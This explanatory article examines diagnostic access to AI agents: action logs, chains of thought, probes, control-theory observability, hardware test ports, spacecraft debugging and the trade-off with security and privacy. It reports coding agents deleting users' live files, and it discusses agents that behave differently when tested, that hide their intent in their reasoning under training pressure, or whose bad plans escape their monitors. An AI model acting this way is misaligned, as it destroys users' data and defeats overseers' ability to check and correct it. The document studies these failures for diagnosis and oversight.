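# Diagnostic access in artificial agents: why makers build it in and why they restrict or remove it

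## What diagnostic access to an artificial agent consists of

Diagnostic access is any built-in means of learning an artificial agent's actions, reasoning or internal state to find faults or check conduct. An artificial agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most recent agents are language models, neural networks that produce text, connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. The maker is the person or company that designs or trains the agent, and the deployer is whoever runs it for users. The two are often the same company. A maker needs diagnostic access to repair the agent, but that access can also expose trade secrets, users' data and evidence against the maker, so people disagree about how much of it should exist and who should have it.

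### The layers of access

Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describe a fairly ordinary fault. A developer gave Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing past stock-option data. Ten went well. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test changes without touching the real files. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. The clean-up step followed these junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

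The accounts agree on the damage but differ on the cause. In the version above, the agent treated the junctions as plain folders. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent wrote a new clean-up script after finding that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror. The new script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it covered only the top level and left everything nested below exposed. Both versions go back to the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. The difference matters to anyone fixing the fault, who would have to either write a safeguard or extend the existing one to nested folders. In the second case, it is also worth asking why the agent wrote an incomplete safeguard.

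The easiest evidence to get is the final answer, the text the agent returns to the user. In this case it was unusually helpful because it included the words "I broke something" and described the damage. But an agent that had misread the junctions throughout could have reported a successful clean-up. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) formally describes a supervisor who sees only this answer. Let *S* be the system's internal state, including the documents it retrieved, the results its tools returned and its intermediate reasoning. An observation model is a function *O* that maps *S* to what the supervisor sees. Under "text-only" observation, *O*(*S*) = *r*, where *r* is the response alone.

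The action log is a time-stamped record of the agent's tool calls, their inputs and their results. A good log would include the text of the clean-up script and the command that started it, which would probably show which account of the deletion is right. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover what happened from it. An entry for "ran clean-up script" with no script attached has the same defect.

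Even a full action log tends to record only the agent's own actions and not what the programs it launched did, as *AgentSpy* (2026) points out. The agent in the deletion case may have issued a single command to run a script, which then deleted the files one by one. The AgentSpy tool therefore collects evidence from the computer system and does not rely on the agent's log.

The chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working out what to do, before its answer or action. If the model had written that the mirror was a disposable copy and safe to empty, a developer would have a possible explanation within minutes. Chan argues in *Visibility into AI Agents* that reasoning logs could help explain why an agent malfunctioned during a long and complex task. Researchers have separately measured how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the action.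 If the maker keeps the chain of thought, it joins the instructions, actions and results in the transcript, the full record of one run.

Diagnostic access can extend below the text to the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers read them with probes, small classifiers that detect a given property. A probe might detect whether the model represented the junctions as links or as folders, but it is hard to know whether such a probe is right. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests its methods on a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical process with a changing hidden state, because one can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about that state after every symbol. Ordinary language allows no such check, since the model's true internal belief is not available. Even in the toy setting, the probe could match the state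 that the network was using more closely than the exact calculation did. Probes are therefore hard to evaluate, because one that disagrees with the facts may still describe the model well.

Training records, which are the furthest from the event, consist of the data, the reward signals and the successive versions of the model from which the maker built the agent. They could not show what happened on the developer's disk, but they might show whether the model's training had ever included a Windows junction, or whether its training tasks rewarded a fast clean-up and never penalised a careless one. Usually only the maker can inspect these records, and only the maker can act on the findings by training the model differently.

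### Debugging, monitoring and auditing

People use these records to find and repair faults (debugging), to watch the agent while it operates (monitoring), and to check its conduct against a rule afterwards (auditing).

A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads an agent's records and flags conduct for review. Chan suggests that a deployer could flag financial transactions above a certain amount for the user to approve. He adds that monitoring works best when a person or program can assess flagged behaviour quickly. A deletion that takes 103 seconds leaves a human reviewer almost no time, so a useful monitor would have needed to block the command before it ran.

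An agent's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given kind of conduct from the records available to it. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, uses the word more broadly to mean the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities before they appear, which he argues is impossible for advanced systems. Even if he is right, a monitor might still be able to catch a deletion in progress.

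Nian and colleagues define auditing as reconstructing behaviour, checking policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. The developer in the deletion case had told the agent to leave the original files alone. A machine can check that instruction as the rule "delete nothing outside the mirror". Their framework allows three verdicts on such a rule: complied, violated and undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry in the record contains, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds.

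For example, a path that runs through a junction looks like a path inside the mirror, even if the file is elsewhere. If the log recorded only the path the script used, and not the file's real location, an auditor could read 55,550 entries that all appeared to be inside the mirror and still not know whether the agent broke the rule.

An auditor of this kind doesn't need the model's internal state. Nian and colleagues use actions that bear on policy as their unit, such as file operations, approvals and external requests, and explicitly leave out "every latent model state". That is reasonable for deciding who did what. But someone debugging the agent also wants to know why, and a record that satisfies the auditor may not help much with that.

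### Observability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has an exact concept, observability, for how much of a system's inside an observer can work out from its outside. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers one must specify now to predict its later behaviour. The outputs are the quantities one can measure directly. A system is completely observable if measuring its outputs over some finite time is enough to determine its whole state.

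Two cars drive along a straight road at a steady 20 metres per second, one starting at the 0-metre mark and the other at the 500-metre mark. The state of each car is its position and velocity. An observer who records position every second writes 0, 20, 40 for the first car and 500, 520, 540 for the second, and can get the velocity by subtracting consecutive readings. An observer who records only velocity writes 20, 20, 20 for both. The two sets of velocity readings stay identical however long the observer watches, so the observer can't use them to work out where either car is.

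Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, a set of lecture slides, works through the same kind of system in matrices. Write the state as *x* = (position, velocity), its motion as *dx/dt* = *Ax*, and the measurement as *y* = *Cx*. The rate of change of the measurement is then *CAx*. Stacking *C* on top of *CA* gives the observability matrix, which converts the unknown state into things the observer can measure. The observer can solve for the state only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent rows, equals the number of state variables. With

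$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the test takes one line for each choice of sensor:

$$\text{position: } C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{rank } 2$$

$$\text{velocity: } C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{rank } 1$$

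The state has two variables, so position passes and velocity fails. A sensor that reported only the sum of the two numbers would also pass. The two lines differ only in the instrument. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows another way to explain the failure. A system is not completely observable if its state variables can be split into two groups such that the second affects neither the first group nor the outputs. When the sensor reads velocity, position belongs to the second group, because it affects neither the velocity nor the reading. Gilbert (1963) concluded more generally that such a system has modes of behaviour that no measurement of the available outputs can reveal.

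An action log, like the velocity reading, can leave an agent's state undetermined. One agent might delete a folder because its model represents it as a disposable copy, and another might delete it even though its model represents it as a link to live files. The log would show the same command for both. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) explains that the rule that takes an agent from state to action is typically not one-to-one, so different states can lead to the same action. The paper also tries a remedy, adding a term to the training reward for how well an outside estimator could work out the agent's state from its actions alone. The estimator did significantly better with this agent than with one trained without the term. So observability depends partly on how the maker trains the agent, as well as on what an observer records.

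*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the definition to Mamba, a type of language model that passes a hidden state along as it reads. High observability means that the hidden state shows up strongly in the scores from which the model picks its next word. The rank test is harder to apply, because it holds for linear systems and neural networks are nonlinear. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear case. For a large language model, the idea is most useful as a warning that more readings from a badly chosen channel may add nothing.

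### Four questions about any channel

Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that someone records or monitors, and gaps can occur in unexpected places. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a second deletion. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script to tidy up temporary folders. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and moved the session to a different model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The test worked, but its clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Someone debugging the deletion from a log that left out the model changes would investigate the wrong model.

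Diagnostic access depends partly on whether the channel reflects the real causes of the behaviour. Anyone can confirm by reading the code that the shared variable name was a cause. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the stronger model might have caught the mistake, but a record of a single run can't establish that; someone would have to repeat the task many times with both models. The same caution applies to explanations the agent writes in its final answer or chain of thought.

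An agent can damage the records needed to diagnose its own mistakes. In the 48,218-file case, TechRadar notes, the damage reached the folders where the version-control system Git kept its stored objects and its own logs, destroying part of the history that would have helped to undo the mistake. Guillemot, by contrast, recovered most of his data, partly from session logs. A tamper-evident log lets anyone detect a later change or deletion, but it does not restore lost contents. Outsiders can also interfere with diagnosis. *AgentSpy* warns that when a language model judges an agent's log, hostile text inside a tool's output can mislead the judge.

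Diagnostic access also depends on who may read the records. Records of what an agent did can reveal a great deal about its user, and Chan worries about surveillance and the sale of personal data. He suggests, among other things, recording less detail, for instance that the agent used a certain tool but not the tool's inputs or outputs. This protects the user but leaves out fields that an auditor may need. Makers also have a commercial worry, because a competitor who obtains enough transcripts can use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

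Access to a model is usually described as black-box or white-box. With black-box access, one can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the activations and the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any input. This makes it possible to use probes and to calculate how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. Some makers offer intermediate access by letting customers see the probability that the model gave to each piece of text. This goes beyond text-only observation, a boundary that *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* calls "a design choice, not a technological constraint". Neither term covers training records, which a maker can withhold even from someone who has the weights.

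Some argue that makers should build diagnostic access in from the start, much as chip designers build test interfaces into hardware, because people can't reliably repair a fault they can't trace. Others argue that makers should restrict or remove access, because any channel that helps someone debug an agent can also help an attacker, a competitor or someone prying into a user's affairs. Still others argue that makers should not make this decision alone, and that the law should require them to keep records, since those records may later be evidence against them.

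## The case for building diagnostic access in from the start

Engineers who favour built-in access usually start from the limits of testing. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor and share data, and their steps can fall in many different orders. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. A fault might appear in only a few of those orders, and the tester usually can't choose which order occurs. According to Beckert's lecture slides, *Formal Specification and Verification*, testers therefore miss failures and often cannot analyse the ones they find because they can't reproduce them.

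Adding instruments after a failure helps only if engineers can repeat the failure. Otherwise, they have only the records that already existed, so the diagnosis depends on what someone chose to record months or years earlier. Nian and colleagues likewise argue that whoever reconstructs an incident involving an agent works from the surviving record and cannot add fields that the system never captured.

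Agents are probably harder to test than most software. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) discuss a family of agents that read untrusted web pages and documents, continue tasks without asking, accept plug-ins, and often have access to a user's files and passwords. They argue that each of these properties is manageable alone but that together they make the system unstable. The paper proposes design principles without testing them, but the difficulty it describes is real, because nobody can test an agent on every web page it might read.

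The other half of the argument is that access is easier to add during design. A test point may then take only a few wires or lines of code, but nobody can rewire a chip after it is manufactured. Access is therefore a kind of insurance. Let *c* be the burden of building it in, *p* the chance of a serious fault that nobody could diagnose without it, and *L* the loss from leaving that fault in place. Building it in is worthwhile when *c* < *pL*. Advocates think *p* is high for any complex system and designers underrate it because they can't list the faults they haven't thought of. Opponents can accept all of this and still dispute *c*, which includes any harm the access itself does.

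### Evolved animals and manufactured agents

Animals did not evolve anything like a debug port for outsiders, because natural selection tends to favour concealment or bluff where rivals can profit from reading an animal's intentions. In their 1984 chapter *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation*, the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins use "mind-reading" to mean predicting what another animal will do from small cues. A dog draws back its lips before it bites, so a rival that notices can get away in time. Once rivals react to bared teeth, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without biting, which is manipulation. In other cases the animal does better by hiding its intentions.

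The maker of an artificial agent benefits from being able to read it. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the maker has to find out why and release a corrected version. No animal has ever had a maker who needed to do this. The pressure that made animals hard to read therefore need not apply to agents, and makers have a reason to build agents that are easy to read.

The contrast with animals is weaker than it first looks, though, because manufactured agents also have unfriendly readers. Krebs and Dawkins also argue that when signaller and receiver share an interest, selection favours quiet signals that take little energy, which they call "conspiratorial whispers". The value of being readable therefore depends on whether the reader shares the interests of the animal or agent. If sellers could see the highest price a purchasing agent would accept, the agent would end up paying that price,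 so its maker wants to be the only one who can read the agent.

Training is also more like natural selection than drafting a blueprint. If a maker penalises an agent whenever a monitor spots a bad plan in its records, training may favour agents whose bad plans don't appear in those records. So although makers have a motive to build readable agents, training may not produce them.

### Scan chains and JTAG

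Chip designers accepted the case for built-in access decades ago. A digital chip stores its state in flip-flops, cells that each hold one bit, and computes its next state with logic gates wired between them. Test equipment touches only the pins at the edge, while most of the gates are inside. A circuit with 40 flip-flops has 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose the flip-flops form a counter that goes up by one each clock tick, and a fault affects only the step after the highest count. At 100 million ticks a second, a tester starting from zero would wait about three hours to see the fault.

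A scan chain removes the wait. The designer gives each flip-flop a second input, wired to the output of its neighbour, and adds a control signal called scan enable that selects between the two inputs. A test then runs as follows:

1. The tester turns scan enable on. The 40 flip-flops now form a single line, and each tick moves every bit one place along it.
2. The tester feeds in 40 bits over 40 ticks. The circuit is now in whichever of the 1.1 trillion states the tester wanted.
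3. The tester turns scan enable off and lets the clock tick once. The gates compute the next state just as they would in ordinary use, and the flip-flops store it.
4. The tester turns scan enable back on and shifts the 40 stored bits out, comparing them with the bits that a sound circuit would produce. The next test pattern moves in behind them.

Unloading one test also loads the next, so a thousand tests take 41,040 ticks, less than half a millisecond at the same clock speed. Suppose a gate should output 1 when both its inputs are 1, but is stuck at 0. The tester loads two 1s, lets the clock tick, and finds a 0 in the flip-flop that the gate feeds. The position of the wrong bit narrows down where the fault is. In control theory terms, the tester can measure and set every state variable.

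The extra circuitry takes up space and slows signals a little. One variant, which adds a latch to hold each cell's value steady, increases the area by about 30 per cent. Even so, scan design is standard in the industry. It is not unusual for every chip in the first batch of a new type to fail testing, and someone then has to find out why. Scan generally doesn't help with timing or temperature faults, and it checks only that the factory built the circuit as designed, not that the design was right.

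JTAG applies the same idea to whole circuit boards. In the 1980s manufacturers began to use chips whose solder joints sat underneath the package, where no probe could reach, and bad connections caused most faults in boards. Engineers formed the Joint Test Action Group in 1985, and the professional body IEEE adopted its method as a standard in 1990. Each chip gets four extra pins, for data in, data out, a clock and a mode signal, and an optional fifth to reset the test logic. Each ordinary signal pin has a one-bit cell behind it, and these cells form a chain around the edge of the chip. To check a joint, the tester shifts a 1 into a cell on one chip, has that chip put the value on the wire, captures the value that arrives at the next chip, and shifts it out. The tester then repeats this with a 0. If the second chip reads the same value both times, the connection is bad.

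Engineers now use the port for much more than checking solder joints. They can use it to halt a processor, step through a program one instruction at a time and read the processor's memory. On most systems they can do this from the first instruction after a reset, which lets them debug the start-up software that runs before any other debugging tool is available. Many consumer products still have the port's contacts on their circuit boards, where attackers can use them too.

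### Two spacecraft

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and during the mission its computer began to reset itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explained the fault in detail in *What really happend on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), an e-mail he wrote to correct a second-hand version of the story.

A single processor ran all the tasks and chose between them by priority. Eight times a second, a scheduling task set up the traffic on the data bus that linked the computer to its instruments, and a distribution task handed out the data that came back. Each time, the scheduling task checked that the distribution task had finished. A task that served the weather instrument had a much lower priority than either.

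The resets happened only when events fell in an unlucky order. The weather task took a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared list. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks interrupted it. The more urgent distribution task then needed the same lock and had to wait for the weather task, which couldn't run because the medium-priority tasks were using the processor. Engineers call this priority inversion, because an urgent task waits for less urgent ones. When the scheduling task next ran, it found the distribution task unfinished and reset the computer. A reset lost none of the data already collected, but it cancelled the rest of that day's activities.

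Testing had failed in both ways Beckert describes. Before launch, the team had tested the highest data rates it expected, but the rates from the surface were higher. The team had also seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it.

The flight software included a trace tool that David Cummings had built to find an earlier bug. It recorded interrupts, messages between tasks and certain operating system calls. The programmers had also written the scheduling task so that this error would stop the trace and dump its contents. The dump was too large to send to Earth, so nobody ever read a trace of a reset on Mars. The team repeated the same activities in the lab on the same software, including the trace tool. The fault appeared in less than 18 hours, and that one reproduction was enough to find the cause, which Reeves writes was then obvious. He agrees with another engineer that the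 team could never have worked it out without such tools.

The team fixed the fault by switching on priority inheritance, a setting that temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the task waiting for it. Jones and Reeves (1997) cite a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky for the method. The operating system's supplier had left the setting off by default to save time. Changing it affected every lock of that kind, so the team tested extensively before sending the patch. Finding the fault would have been little use without a way to send the patch. In the Dr. Dobb's interview *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999), Reeves calls such patches standard procedure: "You always build in the ability to change it."

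Pathfinder was also not set up to transmit its software version number, which would have taken only a few bytes. NASA (2013) describes how, shortly before Pathfinder entered the Martian atmosphere, an unexpected message made the team wonder whether the craft had started an old version of its software, which was still on board. The team had barely ten minutes in which to order a reboot, and no time to request the version number. The landing succeeded, but the engineers had to make a risky decision without knowing which version was running.

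The other case is closer to today's agents. In May 1999 NASA gave control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 to Remote Agent, a program that planned and carried out its own activities from general goals. The craft was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when the 48-hour test began on 17 May, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that the next morning Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine on time. Parts of the program were still running, but the component that issued commands had stopped.

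Remote Agent had deadlocked: part of the program was waiting for something that would never happen. *Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, traces the deadlock to a missing critical section, which would have stopped other threads from interfering partway through an operation. In a common form of this mistake, a task checks whether an event has happened, finds that it hasn't, and goes to sleep until a signal arrives. If the event happens between the check and the sleep, the task misses the signal and never wakes up.

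The case is awkward for anyone who relies on prevention, because NASA researchers had already found this type of error in Remote Agent. They had used Spin, a program that searches through the possible orders of events in a model of the code, to find five errors that the developers agreed testing would have missed. A programmer later made one of the same mistakes in a neighbouring module, which flew with the error in it.

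Ron Garret, one of Remote Agent's programmers, called the read-eval-print loop on the spacecraft "invaluable in finding and fixing the problem" (quoted in *Very Remote Debugging*). The loop reads a command, runs it inside the live program and sends back the result, so an engineer can inspect a variable or call a function without restarting anything. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the experiment went on to achieve all its aims. Garret nevertheless calls it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), because it did not lead to further autonomous missions.

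Both stories come from people who worked on the systems, and engineers are more likely to retell a successful diagnosis than a failed one. The stories are good evidence that built-in access can be decisive, but we can't infer from them how often it is. In the Deep Space 1 case, the first sign of trouble was an engine that stayed on, which the team could see without access to the program's internals.

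### From flight recorders to agents

Aviation relies on the same principle, but its recorders have to survive a crash. After a series of unexplained crashes of the Comet airliner in the 1950s, the Australian scientist David Warren proposed a device that would record cockpit speech and instrument readings. Large airliners now record both. Under US rules, newer ones log at least 88 measurements, including altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls, and keep the last 25 hours. A separate recorder keeps at least the last two hours of cockpit sound. The pilots' conversation often helps to explain why the aircraft behaved as the measurements show.

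The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka extended the idea to robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor readings and the relevant parts of their internal state, so that investigators can work out how and why a machine caused an accident. A driverless car would record its camera and radar data, its commands to the brakes and steering, and the decision that connected the two. The relevant internal state is fairly easy to list if a programmer wrote the decision rules by hand, but it is much less clear in a language model, and two proposals from 2026 define it differently.

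Nian and colleagues would log the agent's tool calls but not the model's internal state. They want each entry to show the inputs, the results, and whether the system allowed the call, blocked it or referred it to a person. The log should also include the steps around each action. In their example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an e-mail. A log of only those two actions would look harmless and leave out three steps: a policy check blocked the first version of the e-mail, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary e-mail from an attempt to get round the rule. The log should also trace responsibility from the user through the agent to any other agent, plug-in or service involved, and make later tampering detectable.

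Their evidence that this adds little overhead comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is under one per cent of even a one-second response. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The attack result is little evidence of how well Aegis would stop attackers who know how it works. The timing result is more persuasive, at least for logging actions, but it doesn't include the overhead of keeping the model's reasoning or activations.

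The paper also tests what investigators can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed about 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, it scored between 21 and 25 per cent, while the methods they compared it with scored at most about 4 per cent. Random guessing would get roughly 17 to 25 per cent right in these groups of four to six agents, so the result is modest unless the measure is stricter than a plain hit rate. The signals have to be added when the agents write the text, so even this substitute for logs has to be part of the design.

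The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them employees of the large AI companies. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces", which include how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also recommends giving users an interface that shows what the agent did on their behalf.

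A record of rejected plans could be very useful to someone debugging an agent. If the agent in the junction case had considered skipping linked folders and rejected the idea, the developer would know where to look. But the log can contain only the plans that the model wrote down, so its value depends on whether written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. The influence of retrieved information is even harder to record. A log can show that the agent read a document before it acted, but only repeated runs without the document could show that it made a difference. The Consensus is good evidence that a broad group of specialists wants this information logged, but weaker evidence that makers can provide it.

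### Instruments that change behaviour

Adding instruments to a system can change the behaviour they are meant to record. Writing a trace takes processor time, and in a program with several threads a tiny delay can change the order of events, which may hide one fault or create another. Pathfinder's engineers dealt with this by leaving the instruments in permanently, following a philosophy that Reeves describes as "test what you fly and fly what you test". If they had removed the trace tool before launch, they would have flown a program that nobody had tested.

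This answer works only if the diagnostic tools were in the same state on the spacecraft and in the lab, which isn't certain. Reeves (1999), in *Priority Inversion*, writes that the debug features were not enabled on the spacecraft, but also that the flight software had the trace facility enabled. If the trace facility was off on Mars, the software's timing there differed slightly from its timing in the lab, though evidently not by enough to hide the fault.

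Developers can often observe an agent without disturbing it. Software that logs tool calls runs outside the model and does not affect its computation, apart from a short delay. Copying activations does not change them. A gate that can block calls can change the agent's behavior, because the agent may try a different route when a call is refused. The resulting record shows how the agent behaves under supervision, and it is still a good guide to the agent in use as long as the deployer keeps the gate in place.

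A harder case is an agent that behaves differently because it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a current problem for safety evaluations. Permanent instruments help a little, because an agent can't use their presence to tell a test from real work. It may still find other cues. The instruments don't help at all if the maker trains the agent on what they show, because that training may change what the agent reveals.

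### Readable but not understood

A scan chain is useful because engineers know what every bit should be. They have the circuit diagram, and software can calculate the correct next state for any pattern they load. Pathfinder's trace was useful for a similar reason, since it recorded tasks and locks that people had designed and named. The maker of a trained neural network can read every weight and activation exactly, as often as it likes, but nobody chose those numbers one by one, so there is no list of correct values to check them against.

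The philosopher Daniel Dennett anticipated this problem in a 1994 paper, *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*. The paper discussed Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues were building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The builders would have monitors showing what was going on inside Cog, but they also wanted it to redesign itself as far as possible. Dennett thought they would therefore probably lose "the standard hegemony of the artificer", the maker's usual claim to know what a thing is doing because they made it. He argued that if Cog ever learned to hold a proper conversation, its own account of what it was doing and why would rival what theorists could learn from the monitors.

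Cog never held conversations, but language models do, so people can now test how far to believe such accounts. Meanwhile, Dennett's argument counts against assuming that a maker with full access to a network's internals knows what the network is doing.

Advocates of built-in access can concede this and still keep most of their case. Engineers can use many of the most useful records, such as the script and the real file paths in the junction case, without any theory of the network. Access to the internals also makes experiments possible. An engineer can restore the same weights, input and random seed, change one set of activations, and see whether the agent still takes the same action, much as a tester loads a chosen state into a chip and runs the clock. Such an experiment can identify a cause inside the network even if nobody can say what each number means.

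Advocates can also point out that researchers may one day learn to interpret a record that makes no sense now, if the maker has kept it. Taken alone, this argument would justify keeping everything forever, and storing the activations for every word an agent reads or writes would cost far more than logging its tool calls. The maker can do this more cheaply by saving what an engineer needs to rerun the agent (the exact version of the model, its inputs, the results its tools returned and the random seed) and recomputing the activations when there is a fault to investigate.

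## The case for restricting access: security, trade secrets, privacy and cost

The inputs and tool results that a maker saves in order to rerun an agent may include the user's e-mails, source code and passwords. People who would restrict diagnostic access start from this overlap between what helps a repairer and what helps a thief. Their case fits the earlier rule that access is worthwhile when *c* < *pL*. Split the burden *c* into *k*, the cost of building and running the channel, and *qH*, where *q* is the chance that someone abuses it and *H* is the resulting harm. The condition becomes

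$$k + qH < pL$$

Security engineers think designers underestimate *q* because they picture only the intended reader. Privacy advocates point out that much of *H* falls on users, who have no say in the design. AI companies add the loss of trade secrets to *H* and, more recently, large computing costs to *k*. All three groups can accept that *pL* is also large.

### Access that works for whoever controls it

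Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, several of his ministers and the mayor of Athens. They used a function that Ericsson had built into its switches, the computers that connect calls. Police with a warrant use this function to copy a suspect's calls to their own line. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the case largely from testimony to a parliamentary inquiry.

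Ericsson's switches could tap a call with the copying software alone. An optional management program let staff enter each warrant and kept a log, so an auditor could compare the taps running in a switch with those a court had approved. A software upgrade in early 2003 put the copying software on Vodafone Greece's switches, although the company had not bought the management program. Vodafone Greece therefore had tapping software it didn't use and no list of approved taps to check for unauthorised ones. Nobody has established who the intruders were.

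Access for wiretapping carries the same risk as access for debugging, because both let someone other than the user see what is happening inside the system. Spinellis notes on his blog that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception is an inviting target.

Diagnostic records also exposed the intruders. In January 2005 an update to their software stopped some text messages from arriving, and a switch produced an automatic failure report. Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in snapshots of programs and data that the switches regularly saved for recovery and diagnosis. Older snapshots let investigators work out how long the tapping had gone on. The interception software had made the intruders' job much easier, but they might have gone on listening for years if the switches hadn't saved those snapshots.

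Secrecy may not keep a diagnostic feature safe, though makers sometimes hope it will. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), researchers at the security company Kaspersky, describe an attack on iPhones that required the victim only to receive a message. Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier around their most sensitive memory, which should hold even against an attacker who has taken over much of the phone. The attackers got past it using a feature of Apple's chips that the phone's own software never used and that the researchers could not find mentioned in any public source code.

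The researchers guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the feature for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. In January 2024, after the engineer Hector Martin explained part of how it worked, they concluded that it gave direct access to the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. They now call it a cache debugging feature, though its purpose is still an inference. Another step in the attack used a known debugging feature of the software that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

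Larin and colleagues never worked out how the attackers learned of the hardware feature. They think protection that depends on secrecy is flawed because every secret comes out eventually. Secrecy can also make the maker look guilty, because outsiders can't easily tell a forgotten test feature from a deliberate back door. According to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*, the Russian government blamed the campaign on the United States, alleging that the US had hacked thousands of Apple phones. Apple denied the claims.

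An interface to an agent's internals might be more dangerous than either of these, because engineers would want to use it to change the internals as well as read them. An engineer who can change an agent's activations to find the cause of a fault can also change what the agent does, and so can an intruder who gains access to the interface. If the agent has the user's passwords, the intruder may be able to make the agent use them without having to steal them. A read-only interface would be safer, but it would rule out the experiments that make access to a neural network's internals most useful.

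### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Users saw only a model-written summary of it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for hiding the full text: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

The monitoring argument is unusual because the purpose of hiding the model's chain of thought is to keep it useful for diagnosis. OpenAI might want to check the chain of thought for signs that the model is manipulating a user, which works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. If OpenAI trained the chain of thought to follow company policies or please customers, the text might look acceptable whatever the model was doing, so the company has to avoid such training. But the text may then contain things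 that OpenAI doesn't want the public to read. Hiding it from the public gives OpenAI less reason to train it to look acceptable.

OpenAI's later work on monitoring supports the claim about training. It found that models can learn to hide their intent while still misbehaving when training directly penalises what they write in the chain of thought. The claim that the text must therefore stay hidden is weaker, because a company could publish the raw text with a warning and still refuse to train on it. Hiding the text also doesn't guarantee that nobody trains on it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let the models that score training runs see chains of thought.

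The argument also applies only to the general public. It doesn't justify withholding the text from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential, or from a developer who wants to debug an agent and doesn't mind unpolished text. To justify that, OpenAI has to rely mainly on competitive advantage.

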